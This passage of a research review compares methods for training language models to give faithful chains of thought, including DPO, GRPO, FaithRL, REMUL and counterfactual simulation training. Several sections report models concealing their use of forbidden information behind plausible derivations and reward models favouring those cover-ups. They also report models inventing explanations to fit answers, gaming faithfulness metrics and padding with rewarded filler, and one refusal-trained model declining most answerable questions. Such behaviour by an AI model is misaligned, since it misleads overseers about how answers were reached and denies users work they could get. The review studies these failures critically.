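The largest model scored 0.748 with the judge after GRPO training and 0.576 after DPO training, although the GRPO version answered only three more of the 200 test questions correctly. Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that the model's reasoning reflects its decision process more faithfully after GRPO than after DPO.

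The scores cannot support that conclusion, because neither measures what produced the answer. A model could work backwards from a guess, write a tidy solution and score well on both. The entailment score may also partly reflect how the models set out their solutions, since GRPO's lead on it is almost as large in the smallest model, where GRPO was less accurate and the judge slightly preferred DPO.

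The two training runs also differed in their data, training signal and number of passes, as well as in when the negatives were made. DPO used about 1,200 pairs from a general GSM8K preference dataset that was not designed to contrast faithful with unfaithful reasoning. GRPO used a similar number of ordinary GSM8K questions and rewarded the model for following the required format, reaching the correct answer and keeping its numbers consistent. Some of these rewards match the judge's criteria. DPO made three passes through its data and GRPO made one.

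At 3 billion parameters, accuracy fell to 16.5 per cent with DPO and 5.5 per cent with GRPO, well below the smaller model's accuracy. Mohammadi and colleagues attribute this to using the same settings at every size. Those settings may also have favoured one method at 14 billion parameters. The comparison used 200 questions and included no scores for the untrained models, so it is weak evidence that online negatives improve faithfulness.

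### FaithRL: penalising individual steps

Ordinary GRPO reinforces or penalises every step in an answer equally. It therefore reinforces bad steps when a guess happens to be right, and penalises good steps when the only mistake is at the end. ORPO has a similar problem with wrong chains of thought that are mostly sound. Gui and colleagues designed FaithRL to treat the steps separately.

They trained models on a version of MuSiQue in which some questions lack a document needed for the answer, so the correct response to those questions is "I don't know". They also listed the facts needed to answer each question. During training, Llama-3.3-70B checked the final answer and compared each sentence of the reasoning with that list.

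The final answer earns a reward that depends on how good the model was before training. Let x₀ be its original rate of correct responses and y₀ its original rate of wrong answers, which Gui and colleagues call hallucinations. A correct response, including a justified refusal, earns +y₀. An unnecessary refusal earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −x₀. If the model has probability p of answering correctly, an attempt beats a refusal on average when

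p · y₀ − (1 − p) · x₀ > 0, or p > x₀ / (x₀ + y₀)

Before training, Qwen2.5-7B got 59.2 per cent of the MuSiQue test right and 16.3 per cent wrong. At those rates, the model should attempt an answerable question only if it is at least 78 per cent likely to be right. For Llama-3.1-8B, with 54.1 per cent right and 32.8 per cent wrong, the threshold is 62 per cent. A reward of 1 for correct answers and 0 for everything else would make any guess worthwhile.

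GRPO then turns these rewards into advantages, and FaithRL multiplies each step's push by a factor that depends on the check. In the best-performing version, the factor is either 1 or 0:

| | Step supported by the listed facts | Step not supported |
|---|---|---|
| Response scores above the group average | Push up | No push |
| Response scores at or below the average | No push | Push down |

Training therefore no longer reinforces unsupported steps that happen to lead to a correct answer, or penalizes supported steps when a later mistake makes the answer wrong.

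The table gives results for Qwen2.5-7B, averaged over MuSiQue and similarly altered versions of 2WikiMultiHopQA and HotpotQA, which the model had not trained on. CRaFT is an SFT method that teaches models to refuse questions they cannot answer.

| Training | Correct (per cent) | Wrong answers (per cent) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 16.2 |
| SFT with refusals (CRaFT) | 58.0 | 8.8 |
| GRPO | 82.8 | 14.4 |
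| GRPO with FaithRL's answer reward | 79.8 | 8.8 |
| GRPO with FaithRL's step factor | 77.8 | 12.0 |
| FaithRL | 82.4 | 7.3 |

FaithRL halved GRPO's rate of wrong answers while giving almost as many correct ones. CRaFT also gave few wrong answers, but mostly because it refused to answer. On answerable 2WikiMultiHopQA questions, CRaFT answered 9.8 per cent correctly, compared with 78.0 per cent for FaithRL.

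The answer reward alone reduced the rate of wrong answers from 14.4 to 8.8 per cent. Adding the step factor lowered it by another 1.5 points and recovered most of the lost correct answers. The step factor alone did worse than the answer reward on both measures. This suggests that making refusal a reasonable option mattered more than penalising individual steps.

The reasoning also improved during training. The share of steps that the listed facts supported rose from 51.4 to 82.5 per cent, while ordinary GRPO showed no meaningful improvement. Gui and colleagues call this reasoning faithfulness, though it is context faithfulness within the reasoning. Because the training rewarded it, results on unfamiliar tasks are more informative.

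That test used GSM8K and MATH500, a set of harder mathematics problems, and a language model compared each written step with the reference solution. FaithRL solved 86.9 per cent of the GSM8K problems and 53.6 per cent of the MATH500 problems, compared with 72.3 and 46.6 per cent for GRPO. On GSM8K, 74.1 per cent of FaithRL's steps agreed with the reference, compared with 67.5 per cent of GRPO's. On MATH500, the shares were 52.3 and 45.2 per cent.

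Gui and colleagues also report a larger gain, from 52.3 to 68.3 per cent, for faithful steps in correctly solved GSM8K problems. But they divide by the steps in all problems, so this figure rises whenever the model solves more problems. The share of steps that were faithful rose from 72.7 to 79.5 per cent within correct solutions and fell from 55.4 to 42.6 per cent within wrong ones.

FaithRL did better than GRPO on mathematics in these results, but we can't tell whether it improved the model, because there are no scores for the untrained one. Both methods may have made the model worse at mathematics, FaithRL less so than GRPO. Gui and colleagues also did not test DPO, so the study provides little evidence of how fixed pairs would have done with the same step-by-step checks.

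### Pairs made during training

A different method, also called FaithRL, creates something close to a preference pair during training. Nie, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps*, check each sentence of a model's reasoning chain against the source. They cut the chain at the first unsupported sentence and have the model continue again from there. The original and new chains share a faithful opening and then diverge, like the two hospital sentences.

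If the original chain earns a reward R and the new one earns R′, the shared opening receives their average. The difference between the rewards affects only the two endings. When the new ending is better, it is pushed up by (R′ − R)/2 and the original ending is pushed down by the same amount. The model therefore learns from the contrast between the endings, which begin where the error began.

Nie and colleagues also score sentences directly. This let the model earn rewards by writing supported sentences that added nothing to the argument, so they introduced a penalty for repeating earlier points.

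The table shows results for two small reasoning models, averaged over five question-answering datasets. Faithfulness is the percentage of answers that a language model judged to be supported by the source. Accuracy is an F1 score against the reference answer.

| Training | DeepSeek 1.5B, faithfulness | DeepSeek 1.5B, accuracy | Qwen3-1.7B, faithfulness | Qwen3-1.7B, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
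| None | 66.2 | 44.9 | 90.1 | 69.3 |
| SFT | 69.7 | 47.3 | 91.1 | 69.0 |
| GRPO, rewarding answers only | 77.3 | 38.7 | 81.8 | 69.9 |
| Nie and colleagues' method | 79.8 | 62.3 | 91.5 | 73.7 |

Without the repeated continuations, the DeepSeek model's faithfulness dropped from 79.8 to 67.2, close to its starting score. This is good evidence that contrasts made during training help, at least in this model. With Qwen3-1.7B, SFT came within half a point of the full method on faithfulness, though not on accuracy.

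### Rewarding a model for disclosing influences

Supported steps may still leave out what decided the answer. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) reward models directly for disclosing it. In their example, a man named Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report. Asked why, a model answers that Jordan wants to be helpful. When the researchers insert the word "secretly", the model answers that he wants to take credit. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention "secretly", because that word changed the answer.

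The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an inserted word that changed the answer, or leaves out one that did not, and 0 otherwise. The trained model is evaluated by the correlation, across a whole dataset, between whether the word changed the answer and whether the explanation mentions it. A model that always mentions the word scores zero, and so does a model that never mentions it. If half the insertions change the answer and mistakes are evenly split between wrong mentions and wrong omissions, a correlation of 0.66 means that the explanation correctly mentions or leaves out the word in about 83 of 100 cases.

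GRPO raised the correlation from near zero to as much as 0.664 on familiar datasets and 0.691 on datasets held out from training. SFT gave a different result when Cheah and colleagues used it to teach models to predict, with a yes or no, whether an insertion had changed their answer. The predictions became accurate, with a correlation above 0.66, but the models still struggled to mention the same influences in their explanations.

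This is not a fair comparison of SFT with reinforcement learning, because the SFT models were never trained on explanations that disclosed anything. A better control would be to fine-tune a model on those of its own explanations that received the reward.

Cheah and colleagues also argue that researchers cannot reuse one model's faithfulness pairs for another, because the same insertion may sway only one of the models. Like faithfulness drift, this limits pairs such as those of Admoni and colleagues. It is a reason to build new pairs, but not necessarily to stop using pairs.

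The learned disclosure was also fairly specific to the type of influence used in training. Models trained on inserted words mostly failed to disclose the influence of a user's stated opinion, and models trained on stated opinions failed to disclose the influence of inserted words. The exception was Llama-3.1-8B, which showed some transfer from inserted words to opinions that Cheah and colleagues could not explain.

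### When faithfulness and correctness compete

*Balancing Faithfulness and Performance in Reasoning via Multi-Listener Soft Execution* (Sivakumaran, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduces REMUL, a method that uses other models to test a chain of thought. REMUL cuts the chain after 25, 50 and 75 per cent of its length, and three "listener" models continue from each cut without seeing the original answer. The original model earns a point each time a listener reaches the same answer, right or wrong, for a maximum of nine points. The idea is that reasoning other models can follow is more likely to be the reasoning that led to the answer.

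They trained Qwen3-14B with different rewards and tested it on four sets of reasoning problems. The table shows averages calculated from their results. The hint column gives the percentage of cases in which the model acknowledged the hint, counting only cases where it changed its answer after receiving one. The last two columns show how much accuracy falls when the researchers cut the reasoning short or insert mistakes. Higher values should mean that the model relies more on what it writes.

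| Training | Accuracy | Hint acknowledged | Reasoning cut short | Mistakes inserted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.3 | 65.9 | 0.429 | 0.697 |
| Listener reward | 48.1 | 69.9 | 0.483 | 0.739 |
| Correctness reward | 54.0 | 63.6 | 0.389 | 0.680 |
| Both rewards added together | 49.8 | 63.7 | 0.428 | 0.697 |
| Reward for acknowledging hints | 46.4 | 78.4 | 0.389 | 0.672 |
| REMUL | 53.0 | 68.4 | 0.462 | 0.728 |

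The listener reward improved all three faithfulness measures but lowered accuracy, while the correctness reward did the opposite. Training on the sum of the two rewards produced a model that was less accurate and no more faithful than the untrained one. During that run, the correctness part of the reward stopped rising.

REMUL avoids the conflict between correctness and faithfulness by training in two stages. It first runs GRPO with only the listener reward, then uses SFT to train the model on correct final answers, with no loss on the reasoning. This kept most of the gain in faithfulness and also raised accuracy. Correctness training was therefore compatible with faithfulness when it used positive examples and did not train the reasoning. The experiment changes both at once, so it doesn't show which mattered.

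The row for acknowledging hints shows a risk of disclosure rewards. That model acknowledged hints far more often but relied less on its reasoning by both of the other measures. Those measures are also flawed. They are based on accuracy, so a less accurate model can score higher just by giving more wrong answers. This could account for part of the listener reward's gain, but it cannot explain REMUL's gain, because REMUL's accuracy rose.

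### Rewarding only the right answer

The final training stage of many reasoning models rewards correct answers without checking the reasoning behind them. *RFEval* (Han, Lee and Do, 2026) tests how this affects the faithfulness of that reasoning. It starts a model's chain of thought with a plausible but flawed argument for a wrong answer and lets the model continue. To pass, the model must be affected by the argument, and its reasoning and answer must agree. It may reject the argument, but only if it identifies the flaw. Correcting the error silently counts as unfaithful.

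For two families of models, they compared public versions from different stages of training. The table gives the percentage of cases that passed.

| Stage | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 59.3 | 65.9 |
| After SFT | 60.1 | 61.4 |
| After reinforcement learning only | 58.7 | – |
| After SFT and reinforcement learning | 46.3 | 50.9 |

Faithfulness fell by 13.7 points in MiMo and 10.5 in Olmo during the reinforcement learning that followed SFT. During SFT, it stayed roughly the same in MiMo and fell by 4.5 points in Olmo. However, Olmo's scores before and after SFT cover different sets of questions, because the test only counts cases where the planted argument contradicts the model's own view. That was true of 42 per cent of cases for the base model and 70 per cent after SFT.

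Han and colleagues suggest that supervised fine-tuning rewards a coherent chain of reasoning as a whole, while reinforcement learning usually rewards only the format and the final answer. In a separate check on DeepSeek models, a commonly used reward for reasoning steps averaged 0.67 for inconsistent outputs and 0.63 for consistent ones, so it did not discourage inconsistency.

The test may exaggerate the effect, because a model that gets better at reaching correct answers has more chances to correct a planted error without mentioning it. MiMo's version with reinforcement learning alone also lost very little faithfulness, so rewarding correct answers doesn't always do damage.

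In Nie and colleagues' experiments, ordinary GRPO made the DeepSeek model's answers more faithful to the source but its reasoning less faithful. Zhou and colleagues compared two versions of Search-R1, a model trained to look up information as it reasons. Their accuracy on Natural Questions was nearly the same, at 48.0 and 48.8 per cent, so a reward based on accuracy would hardly distinguish them. But a judge found that the first version made proper use of the retrieved text 68.5 per cent of the time, and the second 24.1 per cent.

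### When the honest explanation is the rejected one

A scorer that does examine the reasoning can make matters worse if it is given only the text. In *Truthful or Fabricated?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2025) gave Llama-3.1-8B algebra problems along with a "math book" that contained the solution, and told the model not to use the solutions, but it used them anyway. Its accuracy was 18.1 points higher than when the book contained the solution to an unrelated problem, but the share of responses that acknowledged using the book differed by only 1.6 points.

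They then scored responses with a reward model. Correct answers that included an admission of using the book scored lower than those that did not. The reward model could detect an admission, but it could not detect when a model had copied the answer and written a plausible derivation around it.

Picking the highest-scoring of 16 responses raised accuracy from 75.2 to 93.6 per cent and lowered the rate of admission from 2.7 to 1.7 per cent. Ferreira and colleagues used the best and worst of ten responses as the chosen and rejected responses for DPO. The rejected response could therefore be an honest admission and the chosen one a cover-up. They repeated the experiment with a second task, in which the model was supposed to ignore gender stereotypes about professions. In seven of eight comparisons across the two tasks, DPO made the model depend more on the forbidden information without a matching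 rise in admissions.

Online training does not prevent this, because a scorer still cannot detect what the text leaves out when the samples are fresh. With the same reward model, GRPO would make an honest admission less likely whenever it scored below its group's average.

Ferreira and colleagues propose giving the reward model more information instead. They run each problem again without the forbidden solution and, if the answer changes, flag to the reward model that the response probably depended on it. The reward model can then penalise responses that use the forbidden solution, whether or not they admit it. In their two tasks, this made misleading explanations less common. The method works only when researchers know in advance which part of the prompt to remove.

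## Whether gains carry over to other measures, tasks and models

Suppose DPO on hospital records makes a model's descriptions more faithful. That gain could carry over in four ways. It carries over to another dataset if the model also does better on records laid out differently at another hospital, and to another task if the model does better at, say, summarising conversations. It carries over to another measure if the model also improves on a test that wasn't used to choose the training pairs, and to another base model if the procedure also works when a developer starts from Qwen instead of Llama.

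A gain can carry over in one of these ways but not another. Admoni and colleagues' attribution scores rose on new datasets but not under a second attribution method, perhaps because the model had learned to exploit quirks of the first method, which it could do on any dataset. In LongFaith, the gain carried over only partly to other datasets. ORPO beat SFT with every generator on MuSiQue but with only some generators on the others.

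### Six tests of the same reasoning

Most studies score a model mainly with the measure used to select its training pairs. Sun and colleagues built FaithMATE to find out how this training affects other measures. They used three models (Gemma 3 4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B) and two sets of multiple-choice questions: OpenBookQA, which supplies a science fact with each question, and LogiQA, which consists of logic puzzles. For each question, they sampled 40 chains of thought and scored them with one measure. The highest-scoring chain became the chosen response and the lowest-scoring one the rejected response. They used both chains for DPO and only the chosen chain for SFT.

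One OpenBookQA question asks which brake pads would stop a car quickest: wet, missing, worn or dry. The supplied fact is that brakes use friction. The table shows how each measure would test a reasoning chain that includes the step "water reduces friction" and ends with "dry".

| Measure | What the test does | What a faithful chain should show |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Cuts off a third of the chain and asks for the answer | The model becomes less sure of "dry" |
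| Inserted mistake | Changes the step to "water increases friction" and lets the model continue | The model becomes less sure of "dry" |
| Filler | Replaces the whole chain with dots | The model becomes less sure of "dry" |
| Paraphrase | Changes the step to "water diminishes friction" and lets the model continue | The model stays as sure as before |
| Input attribution | Compares how much each word of the question contributed to the answer and to the chain | The contributions are similar |
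| Unlearning | Makes the model forget the step, then asks the question again | The answer changes |

For the first three measures, the score is the drop in the probability of the original answer. If the probability of "dry" falls from 0.9 to 0.6, the score is 0.3. The best paraphrase score is zero, and all the untrained models started slightly below zero. Input attribution is Parcalabescu and Frank's measure, which Admoni and colleagues adapted.

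The unlearning measure changes the model's weights instead of its text. Tutek and other researchers developed the method, which fine-tunes a copy of the model to make the content words of one step less likely. Its loss is

(2/β) · log(1 + [π(step)/π_ref(step)]^β)

This is the DPO loss without the chosen response, apart from the factor 2/β. A penalty keeps the copy's predictions for unrelated steps close to the original ones. Each step is tested on a fresh copy, and the score is the share of steps for which forgetting the step changes the answer. If a chain has four steps and forgetting just one changes the answer from "dry" to "worn", the score is 0.25.

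This test comes closer than a text edit to measuring what the model relies on, but it covers only knowledge that the chain states, so it would miss an influence that the model never mentioned. Making the model forget a step might also damage it more generally. Sun and colleagues avoided mathematics for that reason, because suppressing a number or an operator could disrupt unrelated calculations. The test is also slow, taking about 20 minutes per question on an A100 processor, compared with 0.04 seconds for early answering.

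### SFT and DPO on the same chosen chains

SFT raised scores by an average of 0.013 across all measures, and DPO raised them by 0.020. Both gains are small on scales that run up to 1. Sun and colleagues conclude that imitating faithful chains is not enough and that contrasting them with less faithful ones guides a model better.

Their full results support a narrower conclusion. The averages below, calculated from those results, are split first by dataset and then into the inserted-mistake measure and all other measures.

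| Average change | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| All six measures, OpenBookQA | +0.016 | +0.017 |
| All six measures, LogiQA | +0.011 | +0.023 |
| Inserted mistake, both datasets | −0.012 | +0.041 |
| Other five measures, both datasets | +0.019 | +0.015 |

DPO's advantage comes entirely from the inserted-mistake measure. On the other five measures combined, SFT did slightly better. Three of the four cases in which SFT failed to improve its target measure also involved inserted mistakes. Rejected chains apparently helped the models react to wrong steps, which is useful, but these results don't show that they made the reasoning more faithful in general.

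The training settings may also matter. Sun and colleagues list the learning rate and number of passes for DPO but not for SFT, so it is hard to tell how closely the DPO and SFT runs matched.

Accuracy followed a different pattern from faithfulness. On OpenBookQA, where SFT and DPO were nearly level on faithfulness, SFT raised accuracy by 7.83 percentage points and DPO by 6.30. On LogiQA, accuracy hardly changed, rising by 0.06 points with SFT and 0.07 with DPO.

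Greater confidence could account for some of the faithfulness gains. If removing part of a chain halves the probability of a model's answer, a model that starts at 0.6 loses 0.3, while one that starts at 0.9 loses 0.45. The second model scores higher, although both depend on their chains to the same degree. Dividing each drop by the starting probability would remove this effect.

### From one measure to another

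The next table shows how often each measure improved. Each cell covers 12 trained models, from three base models, two datasets and two training methods. If training had no effect, about six of the 12 would improve by chance.

| Measure used to choose the chains | Early answering | Inserted mistake | Filler | Paraphrase | Input attribution | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 12 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 10 | 10 |
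| Inserted mistake | 8 | 9 | 9 | 4 | 10 | 9 |
| Filler | 10 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |
| Paraphrase | 10 | 7 | 9 | 12 | 12 | 11 |
| Unlearning | 11 | 8 | 11 | 6 | 12 | 12 |

Training on the four text-editing measures improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 cases. Sun and colleagues report that training on the unlearning measure improved scores on the text-editing measures in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. They recommend unlearning as the more reliable training target.

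The counts hardly support that recommendation. Sun and colleagues excluded the Llama model trained with SFT from the LogiQA figure because its results were exceptionally poor. Only one of that model's five scores rose, by 0.0001. If it is included, the LogiQA count is also 24 of 30, and the overall rate is 80 per cent, compared with 83 per cent in the other direction.

Training on unlearning seems to improve the text-editing measures slightly more often than training on another text-editing measure does. It raised them in 36 of 48 cases (75 per cent), while training on one text-editing measure raised the other three in 96 of 144 (67 per cent). This may be because about 95 per cent of the chains with the best unlearning scores also counted as faithful by the text-editing measures.

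A developer might still prefer a faster test. Choosing chains with the filler measure, which takes a fraction of a second, raised the unlearning score by 0.040 on OpenBookQA and 0.026 on LogiQA, about four-fifths of the gain from training on the unlearning measure directly. Choosing them by early answering did nearly as well on OpenBookQA but achieved less than a quarter of the gain from direct training on LogiQA.

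### When two goals pull apart

Training on inserted mistakes lowered the paraphrase score in 8 of 12 cases. A model should react when a mistake changes "reduces" to "increases", but not when a paraphrase changes it to "diminishes". A model could improve on inserted mistakes by following the meaning of each step more closely, which should not change its paraphrase score. It could also improve by becoming more sensitive to any change in wording, in which case it would react to harmless rewording too.

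Sun and colleagues read ten of the chains whose scores had fallen to check for a simpler explanation, poor paraphrasing, and found that the rewording had generally kept the meaning. The conflict seems to depend on the dataset, though, since it appeared in all six cases on OpenBookQA but only two of six on LogiQA.

They suggest that reacting to real changes builds on staying steady under paraphrase, so training for steadiness helps sensitivity, while training for sensitivity can harm steadiness. Training on the paraphrase measure improved early answering and filler scores in most cases, but it improved the inserted-mistake score in only 7 of 12, close to what chance would produce.

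The chains with the largest gains also show that a score can rise for reasons largely unrelated to better reasoning. On a version of the brake question, Qwen2.5-7B at first wrote that dry pads work best and then chose wet pads. After DPO, it wrote that water increases friction by acting as a "bonding agent" and again chose wet pads. Its early-answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The reasoning now matched the answer, but the physics was wrong, and the model may have invented the new explanation to fit its choice.

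In eight other cases, the inserted-mistake score rose sharply and no other text-editing measure showed a comparable gain. All eight chains had been repetitive and became shorter, from 899 to 730 characters on average. Repetition protects an answer from a single altered word, because another sentence makes the same point. Removing the repetition makes the altered word matter more, even if the model reaches its answer exactly as before.

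### How much the models differed

On OpenBookQA, training on one text-editing measure improved another in 18 of 24 cases for Llama, 14 for Qwen and 13 for Gemma. Sun and colleagues note that Llama and Qwen are close in size, so size alone cannot explain the gap. On LogiQA, Llama came last, with 14 cases to Qwen's 19 and Gemma's 18, counting from their results. Which model suits the method best may therefore depend on the dataset.

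Results on the unlearning measure also varied. Text-editing measures improved them in at least seven of eight cases for every model on OpenBookQA, but in only three of eight for Gemma on LogiQA.

Sun and colleagues calculated 95 per cent confidence intervals for two of the six combinations of model and dataset, and in each, 43 of 50 intervals excluded zero. For Llama on OpenBookQA, 37 of the 43 were gains and 6 were losses, with all the losses on the paraphrase measure. For Gemma on LogiQA, 34 were gains and 9 were losses, with five of the losses on the unlearning measure.

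These intervals come from resampling the test questions, so they measure how much the results depend on which questions were in the test, but not how much retraining the model would change the scores.

### Merging models trained for different measures

Because training on no single measure improved all the others, Sun and colleagues tried merging models. They added the weight changes from two DPO models, each trained on a different measure, to the base model without further training. Merging the early answering and filler models worked best. The table shows Llama's scores on OpenBookQA.

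| Model | Early answering | Inserted mistake | Filler | Paraphrase (best is 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.121 | 0.097 | 0.155 | −0.022 |
| Trained on early answering | 0.148 | 0.122 | 0.154 | −0.004 |
| Trained on filler | 0.167 | 0.138 | 0.179 | −0.011 |
| Merged | 0.376 | 0.226 | 0.380 | −0.040 |

The merged model gained 0.255 on early answering, more than three times the sum of the two separate gains. Sun and colleagues call this synergy, but it might also come from moving the weights further. They do not report the scaling factor, and adding two sets of changes at full strength moves a model further from its starting point than either set does alone. Enlarging the changes from a single model by the same amount would be a good control.

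They also don't report the accuracy of the merged models. A model that had become worse at answering unaided would depend more on its chain, so its scores on the first three measures would rise. All 18 merged models, six for each base model, did worse than their base on the paraphrase measure, even though nine of them included a model trained specifically on that measure. Merging therefore did not resolve the conflict between sensitivity and steadiness.

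Sun (2026), whose doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* includes the FaithMATE study, acknowledges that FaithMATE shows how the measures relate but not which of them captures genuine faithfulness. The published comparisons also don't test transfer between datasets, since none of them trains a model on OpenBookQA and tests it on LogiQA, or the reverse.

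### New datasets and new influences

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, tested new datasets and found some of the clearest transfer. They gave a model two-option questions containing a cue, such as a claim that a Stanford professor favours one answer. A second model, the simulator, read the chain of thought and predicted what the first model would have answered without the cue. If the prediction was wrong, the first model rewrote its chain to state how the cue had affected its answer. Training used the rewritten chain as a positive example and the original chain as a negative one.

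Their score is the square root of the product of two rates: how often the simulator detects a cue that changed the answer, and how often it correctly reports no influence. With rates of 80 and 95 per cent, the score is 87. Hase and Potts trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, and tested it on three other datasets.

| Test questions | Before training | After training |
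|---|---|---|
| MMLU (new questions) | 51.0 | 79.1 |
| ARC (science) | 54.7 | 89.8 |
| ETHICS (everyday moral judgements) | 35.8 | 63.6 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 24.7 | 71.8 |

The gains on unfamiliar datasets were about as large as the gain on MMLU, or larger. Training also helped with cues the models had never seen. But in Cheah and colleagues' experiments, learning to disclose inserted words mostly did not help with stated opinions. Hase and Potts's unseen cues may have been easier because, like the training cues, they all pushed the model towards an answer.

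Cues that warned a model against an answer were much harder. When Hase and Potts directly trained Qwen3-235B on such cues, it learned the training examples perfectly, but its score on new questions rose only from 53 to 57. They suspect that the model handles negation poorly.

They also trained separate models on more general changes to a question, such as replacing "most" with "least". The simulator's accuracy rose by only a few points at best, and on MMLU it fell slightly. They saw no transfer between this task and the one with cues. A related experiment suggests that this is because a model can disclose a cue in front of it, such as a professor's opinion, more easily than it can anticipate every way someone might change the question. When the cue appeared only in the second version of a question, the model had to predict which influence to discuss before seeing it, and was often wrong.

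Larger models gained more. On unseen cues, training raised Qwen3-4B's score from about 35 to 61 and Qwen3-235B's from about 35 to 70. The 30-billion-parameter model did about as well as the largest, so the advantage of size seems to level off.

The study provides less evidence about negative examples. Its loss adds a penalty of −λ · log(1 − p) for each one, where p is the probability of the whole unfaithful chain. Varying λ between 0.1 and 1 made little difference, possibly because the penalty has almost no gradient when p is tiny. For a chain of 100 tokens with a typical token probability of 0.8, p is about 2 in 10 billion. Applying the penalty to each token would make it much stronger, but the printed formula does not do this. ORPO avoids the problem by averaging over tokens. Training on faithful chains alone did worse, but that version also dropped the extra weight on the most informative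 chains, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the negative examples.

*Metis-SPECS* (2025) compares SFT and DPO more directly, though it measures task performance instead of faithfulness. It used each method to train a vision-language model on the same chosen responses. SFT learned the trained answer format fastest, while DPO did better when the test required a different format. DPO with an added SFT loss generalised best. If faithfulness follows the same pattern, testing only on the training format could underestimate what rejected responses contribute.

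### From workplace problems to science exams

*D-CoT* (Ubukata, 2026) used ORPO to teach Qwen3-8B to reason in a more orderly way. The 5,079 training pairs were about workplace problems such as failing computer systems, supply chains and office politics. Chosen responses marked separate stages for checking facts, calculating and exploring alternatives. Rejected responses were competently written but had a specific flaw, such as proposing solutions before establishing the facts or sending people near live power lines.

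The tests were very different from the training material. Accuracy rose from 55.7 to 64.7 per cent on MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects, and from 43.0 to 52.9 per cent on GPQA-diamond, a set of 198 very difficult science questions. Ubukata had removed training examples that closely resembled either test, so memorised answers probably don't explain the gains.

Much of the GPQA gain came from the trained model finishing its answers more often. The untrained model gave no usable answer 30.9 per cent of the time, compared with 3.5 per cent after training, and its responses were almost three times as long as the trained model's. Ubukata corrected for this by giving each missing answer the 25 per cent credit expected from guessing. The reported scores are then 50.8 per cent before training and 54.5 per cent after, although the stated rule gives 53.8 for the second. The correction reduces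 the gain from ten points to three or four.

The same problem may affect MMLU-Pro, where the limit was 2,048 tokens. The untrained model used 1,742 on average, so it probably reached the limit on many questions. Learning to reason briefly is useful, and the habit carried over from office problems to chemistry, but a larger token limit might have helped the untrained model as much.

Ubukata did not measure faithfulness. A shorter chain could be more faithful if the model had dropped steps that did not affect its answer, or less faithful if it had stopped writing down doubts that did. Accuracy is a poor substitute for measuring faithfulness. In Somov and colleagues' experiment with claims about tables, DPO raised Llama-3.1's accuracy from 46 to 76 per cent but hardly changed how often its answers matched both the original and the edited reasoning.

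D-CoT also can't show what the rejected responses added. Ubukata reports that SFT alone weakened the model's general performance in preliminary runs, but gives no figures. With λ at 0.1, ORPO is close to SFT. The experiment used only one base model, and others might respond differently.

### Which studies tested which kind of transfer

The table covers the main studies that trained on both good and bad responses. A dash means that there is no relevant result.

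| Study | Another dataset | Another task | Another measure | Another base model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duong and colleagues, SCOPE | Separate training for each | Separate training for each | Yes, human judges agreed | Mostly |
| Yang and colleagues, LongFaith | Mixed | – | Varied with the answer score | – |
| Bi and colleagues, Context-DPO | Yes, on other altered passages | No, worse on altered science passages | – | Yes at first, but not for Qwen3-8B in a later rerun |
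| Admoni and colleagues | Yes | – | No, not to a second attribution method | Yes for two Llama models, barely for Qwen2.5-7B |
| Somov and colleagues | – | – | Partly, as consistency sometimes rose without a better response to edits | Varied with the task |
| Sun and colleagues | – | – | Often, but least for paraphrase | Yes, with a different pattern for each model |
| Hase and Potts | Yes | No, not between cues and general changes | – | Yes, with smaller gains for the smallest model |
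| Ubukata | Accuracy only | Accuracy only | – | – |
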